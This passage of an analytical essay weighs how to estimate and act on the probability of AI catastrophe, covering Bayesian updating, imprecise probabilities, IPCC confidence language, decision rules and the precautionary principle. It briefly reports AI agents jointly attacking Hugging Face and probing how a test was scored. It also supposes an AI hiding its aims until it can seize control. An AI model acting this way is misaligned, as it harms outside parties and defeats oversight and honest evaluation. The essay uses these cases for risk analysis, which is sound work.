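| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

All three people have responded correctly to the same evidence, and they still disagree widely. The third person can reach 95 per cent this way only because they started at 90.

A ratio of 2 might come from considerations that point in different directions. The agents cooperated to attack an outside company in pursuit of a goal unrelated to harming it. Instrumental convergence would lead us to expect this kind of behaviour, and someone might think it three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. However, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and outside investigators were able to study it. If such an open response is only two-thirds as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the combined ratio is 3 × 2/3 = 2.

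Other people could reasonably choose different figures. A sceptic might say that careless testing would produce incidents like this whether or not AI will cause a catastrophe, which would put the ratio close to 1. METR also found that the agents were trying to find out how a test was scored. That is much less alarming than trying to gain power, though it shows that agents may do serious damage for trivial reasons.

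People who say the incident made them more worried should also have become slightly less worried with each period that passed without one. Suppose the person at 10 per cent had put the chance of an incident like this by the end of July at 30 per cent. If none had happened by then, their estimate should have fallen to about 6.5 per cent.

### What would the camps predict differently?

An event can settle a dispute only if the two sides gave it different probabilities beforehand, but in the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 questions about the near future. Participants in the 2023 study worked hard to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their views closer together, but the expected effect of one of the best was to close only about 5 per cent of the gap.

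That question was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their minds, while the worried group would be reassured if years passed without one. The attack on Hugging Face comes close to such a demonstration, but breaking into a company's computers isn't the same as surviving an attempt to switch the system off.

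For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find better questions. They collected 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. The 2023 study suggests that a single list won't suit everyone. Its worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while its sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power.

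The groups' four main disagreements suggest what to watch for:

| Disagreement | Would support the worried group | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| How soon AI far exceeds humans at everything | AI runs long projects in many fields without help | Many tasks go on needing people, especially physical ones |
| How often AI develops dangerous goals | More capable systems seek power more often, despite better training | Developers find such behaviour early and their corrections last |
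| How hard it is to kill everyone | AI makes lethal technologies much easier to produce | Defences improve at least as fast |
| How well society responds | Companies and governments carry on after clear warnings | They slow down or change course, and keep to it |

A sceptic would need many such observations to reach the worried group's position. Someone who starts at 0.12 per cent needs eight independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, to get above 20 per cent. Eight incidents involving similar agents at the same company would count for much less, because they would probably have the same cause.

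Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds about AI risk. This is reasonable if their peers have studied evidence that they themselves haven't seen. But if everyone waits for everyone else, a whole group can keep its view after the evidence has changed, or change its view because of a single announcement.

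## Deciding when no single probability can be defended

People who have studied the same arguments, surveys and incidents still put the probability of an AI catastrophe anywhere from far below 1 per cent to above 99 per cent. Governments and companies can't wait for them to agree, because carrying on as before is also a choice. They need a way to describe honestly how little anyone knows, and to decide without relying on a probability nobody can defend.

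### Giving a range instead of a number

An *imprecise probability* is a range or set of probabilities used in place of a single number. Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, among others, developed the idea. Levi's set contains every probability that a person's evidence permits, and Joyce compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. Walley treats the ends of a range as prices. If someone's range for an event is 2 to 60 per cent, they would pay up to 2 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, sell one for 60 cents or more, and do neither at prices in between.

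In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill use an example from the philosopher Karl Popper to explain the appeal of giving a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Someone has to give the probability that a coin will land heads. If they have watched 1,000 tosses and about half were heads, a probability of 0.5 describes their position well. If they know nothing about the coin, Bradley and colleagues think the evidence may support only a set of probabilities, perhaps everything from 0 to 1.

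A forecaster who can't defend a single probability of 30 per cent may find it just as hard to explain why her range starts at 2 per cent instead of 1. New evidence can also widen a range. Suppose an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. If she updates both ends of a range of 2 to 60 per cent, it becomes 4 to 75 per cent. A range of 0 to 100 per cent doesn't change at all, so a person who claims complete ignorance can never learn from such incidents.

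### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates the probability of a finding separately from the quality of the evidence for it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) assigns fixed probability ranges to words for *likelihood*. "Very likely" means 90 to 100 per cent, and "unlikely" means 0 to 33 per cent. *Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high, and depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. The guidance tells authors not to interpret confidence as a probability. It also tells them not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, which rules out Alexander's 50 per cent rule.

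Bradley and colleagues give an example from the 2013 assessment, which estimated how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The assessment stated with high confidence that the warming was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and with only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C.

Brian Hill's model, which Bradley and colleagues adapt to the IPCC's language, represents confidence with nested probability ranges. Someone might estimate the probability of rain tomorrow at 40 to 60 per cent, be more confident that it is between 30 and 70, and be more confident still that it is between 10 and 90. The model needs only this ordering, so nobody has to say *how much* more confident they are in one range than another. This is sensible, since a person who can't give a precise probability will rarely have a precise measure of confidence either. In *Navigating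 confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply to a critic who advised against the proposal to make the IPCC's practice more systematic in this way.

Under the IPCC's rules, p(doom) would probably receive neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only "limited evidence, low agreement". They should also assess conditional findings separately from the conditions they depend on. An AI risk assessment that followed these rules would therefore assess whether anyone will build superintelligence separately from what would happen if someone did.

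### The Bayesian reply

*Bayesians* think people should represent every uncertainty with precise probabilities and choose the option with the best average result. Bradley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that climate policy lacks firm probabilities but advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values". *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) applies the same approach to AI. It considers a view about morality that, if true, would undermine the argument for AI risk, and concludes that this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe, but not to zero. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that it is unclear how to assign probabilities to claims about the nature of morality.

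A Bayesian can describe the difference between the two coins without using a range. *Resilience* is how well a credence holds up against new evidence. Suppose the person who knows nothing about the coin starts out thinking every bias equally likely, so that Laplace's rule of succession applies:

| | Before | After one more head | After ten more heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier tosses | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.917 |
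| 1,000 earlier tosses, half of them heads | 0.500 | 0.5005 | 0.505 |

Both credences start at 0.5, but the one based on 1,000 tosses hardly moves with new evidence. The Bayesian can't express this difference with a single number, so she also has to say what she would believe after various observations. But these are all ordinary probabilities, and she can still use one number to decide on a bet today.

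Bradley and colleagues object that many people would prefer to bet on the tested coin, a preference a Bayesian can't have if both coins offer the same chance of the same prize. In a single bet, this preference gains nothing on average. Over many bets, the untested coin is more attractive to someone who can choose heads or tails each time, because they might discover that it is biased and profit from the bias.

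The objection is stronger when a wrong number could do great harm. As Bradley and colleagues argue, policymakers may reasonably refuse to base an important decision on guesses made only because the theory required a precise figure. The Bayesian can answer that refusing to give a figure doesn't remove the guesswork, since any choice favours some probabilities over others.

### When even a range seems too much

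Grossi distinguishes *risk*, where people know the odds, from *uncertainty*, where the odds are unknown or don't exist. He finds two kinds of uncertainty in the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. *State-space uncertainty* means people don't know all the relevant possibilities, such as ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. *Option uncertainty* means they don't know what a choice would lead to.

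Grossi concludes that p(doom) probably has neither a number nor a range, and that people can give only a conditional figure, such as the probability of destruction if no unknown survival story succeeds. This seems too pessimistic about ranges. As Dung pointed out, leaving out survival stories can only make the risk look too high. So if the moderate optimist's estimates for the four known stories are right, her range is 0 to 6.25 per cent, which could be narrow enough for some decisions. Grossi's point is more serious if unknown factors could also weaken the known safeguards, because her estimates for those safeguards would then be unreliable too.

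Popper's followers have a more basic objection. Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew today what scientists will discover next year would already have discovered it. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on future discoveries about how to control it. On this view, a probability of catastrophe doesn't measure anything, and people should criticise the explanations behind a forecast instead of its number. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion from the lack of comparable past events.

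Popper's argument has the same limit as Yampolskiy's similar argument about predicting a superintelligence. It shows that people can't predict the content of a discovery, but they may still be able to predict a broad result that many different discoveries would lead to. People also still have to choose what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. Experts' probabilities are often imprecise and disputed, but people have to use them because doing nothing is also one of the options.

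In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, Richard Ngo argues that disagreements about Knightian uncertainty, another name for deep uncertainty, are a large part of why "rationalists" and other people fail to understand one another. These rationalists belong to an online community whose members routinely express beliefs as probabilities. Many other people think it improper to give a probability without a model they can trust. To them, "there is a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe" sounds like a claim to knowledge the speaker doesn't have. A speaker following their norms might instead say that catastrophe is a serious possibility and give reasons the audience can examine.

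This is good advice for starting a conversation, but "serious possibility" might mean 2 per cent or 60, and listeners may eventually need to know which. Ngo himself has mixed feelings about the word "Knightian" because it makes uncertainty sound impossible to reduce, when people have several ways of reducing it or dividing it into kinds. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly attributes most of the uncertainty about advanced AI to a lack of knowledge, and recommends tracing how particular hazards could lead to harm.

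These views give different accounts of what a forecaster might mean by "95 per cent, with low confidence":

| View | What becomes of the claim |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Her credence is 95 per cent. "Low confidence" means that new evidence could move it, though she can give at most a 1 in 10 chance to its ever falling to 50 per cent. |
| Imprecise probability | 95 per cent is one figure in a wide range, and she should state the range. |
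| IPCC | The figure is too precise for the evidence. She should give a wider range that deserves more confidence, or just describe the evidence and agreement. |
| Grossi | 95 per cent is a conditional figure, which assumes that she hasn't missed a way to survive. |
| Knightian norms | She should call catastrophe a serious possibility and explain why. |
| Popperian | The number has no meaning, and people should judge her explanation. |

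Only the Bayesian would act on 95 per cent as it stands, and even she should check whether "low confidence" refers to doubts she has left out of that number. For example, her argument might imply a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe, while she gives the argument itself an 80 per cent chance of being sound. If she puts the chance of catastrophe at 27 per cent when the argument is unsound, her overall credence in catastrophe should be about 81 per cent.

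### When the exact probability doesn't matter

People usually need to know only whether a probability is high enough to justify doing something. Suppose a safety measure has a certain cost C, and would cut the probability of a loss L by a fraction r. If the probability is p without the measure, it is (1 − r)p with it. The average loss is pL without the measure and C + (1 − r)pL with it, so the measure is worth taking if:

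C + (1 − r)pL < pL

Rearranging gives:

p > C / (rL)

Suppose the catastrophe would be a loss of 100 units, and the measure costs 5 units and halves the probability of catastrophe. The threshold is then 5 / (0.5 × 100), or 10 per cent.

If a group's estimates range from 15 to 95 per cent, everyone in it should support the measure, and settling their large disagreement about the future wouldn't change the decision. If the estimates range from 2 to 60 per cent, the threshold for supporting the measure falls inside the range. The measure loses 4 units on average at 2 per cent and gains 25 at 60 per cent, so the range alone doesn't determine whether to support it.

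*High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* recommends that, before estimating the probability of catastrophe, people find the thresholds at which their decision would change. If they would make the same decision at any probability between 10 and 90 per cent, and all the plausible estimates lie between those figures, they don't need a more precise estimate. If a threshold lies within the range of plausible estimates, they should ask whether further research would be worth the effort. If so, they should break the problem into parts and concentrate on those that could change the decision.

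How probable a catastrophe must be to justify a measure depends on the measure's cost and how much risk it removes. A measure that cost 0.25 units and removed a quarter of the risk would be worth taking if the probability of catastrophe were above 1 per cent, so the group with estimates of 2 to 60 per cent could agree on it. A group that can't agree on a ban may find several cheaper measures that all its members support.

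The threshold also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. If the loss were 10,000 units instead of 100, the threshold for the original measure would fall from 10 to 0.1 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who weighs economic growth from AI against the danger of extinction. Even when the long-run risk seems almost negligible, the planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, particularly if she cares a lot about the future. She would give up more if AI made growth faster, because humanity would have more to lose.

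Taken too far, this reasoning seems to justify almost any precaution against any far-fetched disaster, as long as the loss would be large enough. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is true of many estimates, but a sceptic who puts the probability at one in a million can reasonably reply that those estimates are what is in dispute.

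### Four ways to choose with a range of 2 to 60 per cent

With only the original measure to consider, most rules favour taking it, because it gains much more at the top of the range than it loses at the bottom. The differences between the rules become clearer if we add a drastic measure that costs 25 units and removes nine-tenths of the risk. All the figures are still invented:

| Option | Average loss if p is 2% | Average loss if p is 60% | Mean of the two | Largest regret |
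|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 60 | 31 | 29 |
| Moderate measure | 6 | 35 | 20.5 | 4 |
| Drastic measure | 25.2 | 31 | 28.1 | 23.2 |

Each option is best somewhere in the range: doing nothing below 10 per cent, the moderate measure between 10 and 50, and the drastic measure above 50.

**Expected utility with an averaged credence.** Someone who gives the two ends equal weight has a credence of 31 per cent and chooses the moderate measure. She would do nothing only if she gave the lower end more than about 86 per cent of the weight. *Dissolving AI Risk* warns that averages can mislead when estimates differ this much, but the geometric mean of odds, which it recommends instead, gives 15 per cent and leads to the same choice. Under this rule, someone still has to choose the weights, which can be as hard to defend as a single probability.

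**Maximin expected utility.** This rule avoids weights by comparing only the worst average result for each option. In symbols, if S is the set of probabilities and EU_p(a) is the expected utility of option a under probability p, it chooses the option with the highest value of:

V(a) = min over p in S of EU_p(a)

Every option does worst when the risk is 60 per cent. At that level the drastic measure has a loss of 31 and the moderate one 35, so the rule selects the drastic measure, even though it would be 19.2 units worse than the moderate one if the risk were 2 per cent. Bradley and colleagues consider the rule arguably too cautious for this reason, and describe others that give some weight to better cases. With a weighted average of each option's best and worst figures, the drastic measure wins only if the worst figure gets more than about 83 per cent of the weight.

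A rough version of the precautionary principle forbids policies that carry a significant probability of very serious harm. Suppose "significant" means more than 10 per cent. At the top of the range, where the probability is 60 per cent, regulators would need the drastic measure, which would lower it to 6 per cent, because the moderate one would leave it at 30. At the bottom, they wouldn't need to do anything. People can't apply the principle with confidence if they can't say which side of the threshold the probability is on. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) finds the same problem in debates about whether AI can suffer.

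**Robust decision making** looks for a plan that does reasonably well across a wide range of possible futures, even if it isn't the best in any one. Researchers at RAND, including Robert Lempert, developed the approach for long-term policy, and Mastrandrea and colleagues cite their work when they recommend information that supports decisions across such a range. One way to measure a plan's robustness is by its *regret*, the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. At either end of the range, the moderate measure is at most 4 units worse than the best option, so it is much more robust than the other two.

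Planners can also look for options that let them learn more before they commit. Suppose that, at a loss of 1 unit, they can set up tests that show which end of the range is right, and then take the drastic measure only if the risk proves to be 60 per cent. Their expected loss is 3 units if the risk is 2 per cent and 32 if it is 60 per cent. The mean of the two is 17.5, which is lower than the mean for any option in the table. A planner using maximin expected utility would still take the drastic measure immediately, because its worst-case expected loss is 1 unit smaller.

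But testing first works only if the warning arrives in time. If it doesn't, and people take no other measure, the loss at 60 per cent is 61 units. Testing first is better on average than the moderate measure only if a needed warning has at least a 79 per cent chance of arriving in time. Two forecasters who agree on the overall probability of catastrophe could therefore want different policies. One who expects AI to conceal its aims until it is ready to take control would doubt that the warning will come in time, while one who expects many smaller accidents first would find the plan attractive.

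Hill suggests that the range of probabilities should depend on the stakes. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with riding a bus without a ticket. Both may involve a small, imprecise chance of a bad result, but it seems reasonable to require more confidence before building the plant. In Hill's model, requiring more confidence means using a wider range. Someone might use 12 to 30 per cent when deciding on a small research grant and 2 to 60 per cent for an international ban.

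Hill's model supports a demand often made by opponents of a ban, that such a costly policy requires high confidence that AI is dangerous. The model also applies to permission to build superintelligence. If a government needs high confidence that the risk is above 10 per cent before it restricts AI, it also needs a reason for letting companies proceed without high confidence that the risk is below 10 per cent.

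### Which worst case?

To apply a rule that protects people from the worst case, someone has to specify the worst case. Suppose a critic of the drastic measure describes a future in which it drives AI research into a secret military project, raising the probability of catastrophe to 80 per cent. The expected loss would then be 105 units, with 25 from the measure itself and 80 from the risk of catastrophe. Maximin expected utility now favours the moderate measure instead. But if someone else suggests that the moderate measure would hand the lead to a careless rival, with the same 80 per cent risk, its worst case becomes a loss of 85 and the rule favours doing nothing.

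Both stories are conceivable, so a person could reverse the recommendation just by imagining a terrible outcome that a policy might cause. Worst-case reasoning therefore has a problem similar to that of the principle of indifference, whose answer depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, try to make decisions without a defensible single probability less sensitive to which states of the world are listed as possible. In standard decision theory, a state is either on the list or off it. They propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees needn't add up to 1, so people can take one state more seriously without taking another less seriously.

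With full membership, the secret military project raises the drastic measure's largest regret from 23.2 to 70, because the moderate measure would lose only 35 in that future. If we multiply the regret of 70 by a membership of 0.1, it falls to 7 and doesn't affect the comparison. That future counts against the drastic measure only when its membership exceeds about a third.

Dominitz and Manski show that the weighted version of maximin often fails basic tests that weighted versions of expected welfare and minimax regret always pass. (Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.) For example, if a rule already recommends the best option for some state, taking that state more seriously shouldn't change the recommendation. This is a good reason to prefer minimax regret to maximin when the list of states is doubtful. However, someone still has to choose the degrees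 of membership, and they could choose them to get the policy they want.

They also suggest setting limits on how good or bad each option could be in a future that nobody has listed, without giving that future a probability. For AI, people would have to say how much worse than extinction an unforeseen outcome could be, or how much harm a delay could do in ways they haven't considered. Those limits would be hard to defend, but stating them would at least show what the recommendation is based on.

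### Precautions can also do harm

So far, we have assumed that we know each measure's harms and its effect on the risk, but for real measures we know neither. Delaying AI might cause deaths by postponing cures for diseases. It might also do very little harm if developers can provide most of the benefits with safer systems.

If the cost of the moderate measure could be anywhere from 1 to 20 units, the threshold could be anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent, and estimates of 15 to 95 per cent would no longer settle the choice. People willing to use an average cost can still calculate a single threshold, but it will be no more reliable than that average.

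A precaution could also increase the risk. Grossi gives the example of a powerful AI that emerges despite an attempted ban, learns from historical records that people tried to prevent its existence, and treats them as a threat. The example is speculative, but it shows how r could be negative. In that case, no threshold could justify the precaution as a way of preventing catastrophe, because a higher initial risk would make it more harmful.

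The same doubts apply to building AI quickly. The benefits of speed are uncertain, and the first companies to build it might make later mistakes harder to correct. Anyone who counts every possible harm from delay but only the expected benefits of speed is judging delay by its worst case and speed by its average.

### One decision or many?

The precautionary principle has a legal as well as a philosophical history. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the existential threat from AI is among the risks whose existence scientists dispute. International law could in theory require precautionary regulation of such a risk, but opponents of regulation cite the same scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for it.

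Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, points out that the precautionary principle doesn't specify whether to judge each decision separately or a whole series together. This problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities and the threshold. Suppose that every new AI system adds a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and that regulators refuse to accept more than 5 per cent. If they judged each system separately, they would approve it, but the total risk would pass 5 per cent with the 52nd system and reach 9.5 per cent after a hundred. Approving each system may even seem obligatory, because each offers large benefits at very little risk.

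Regulators can't find a policy that both ways of applying the principle support, because one recommends going ahead and the other recommends caution. Vredenburgh expects politicians to choose whichever scope suits their short-term interests, as she thinks they have with climate change.

The problem is especially clear for what she calls aggregative risks, which build up as AI spreads through connected institutions. She compares them to a financial crisis. Banks can reduce their reserves for decades without much visible harm, until a shock they could once have survived brings down the whole system. Small accidents may never provide a warning in such cases, so she recommends monitoring how well the system would withstand a shock, as central banks now do with stress tests.

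In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics but think an ideal use of the principle would still lead to a ban at some point. They argue that this year's development makes next year's more likely, because society becomes dependent on AI and less able to turn back, and that regulators should count this effect as part of the risk of each decision. They add that the total risk would eventually cross the permitted level, even if nobody could say exactly when.

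This is a convincing answer to regulators who look only at the next system. In practice, they could set a limit on total risk in advance and count each new system's risk against it, as some countries do with carbon emissions. But they would need to estimate how much risk each system adds, and if those estimates also range from 2 to 60 per cent, they would have to choose which end to count against the limit.

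Vredenburgh also doubts that governments can rely on an accident to bring about a ban. A regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be treating the accident's victims as a means to an end. Responding to two other critics, Cappelen and colleagues say they propose only to make use of accidents that happen anyway, without causing or allowing any. In their reply to Vredenburgh, they add that coordination between countries would also be a problem. If Europe banned advanced AI as a precaution while the United States and China continued to develop it, Europeans would bear the costs of the ban and most of the danger would remain.
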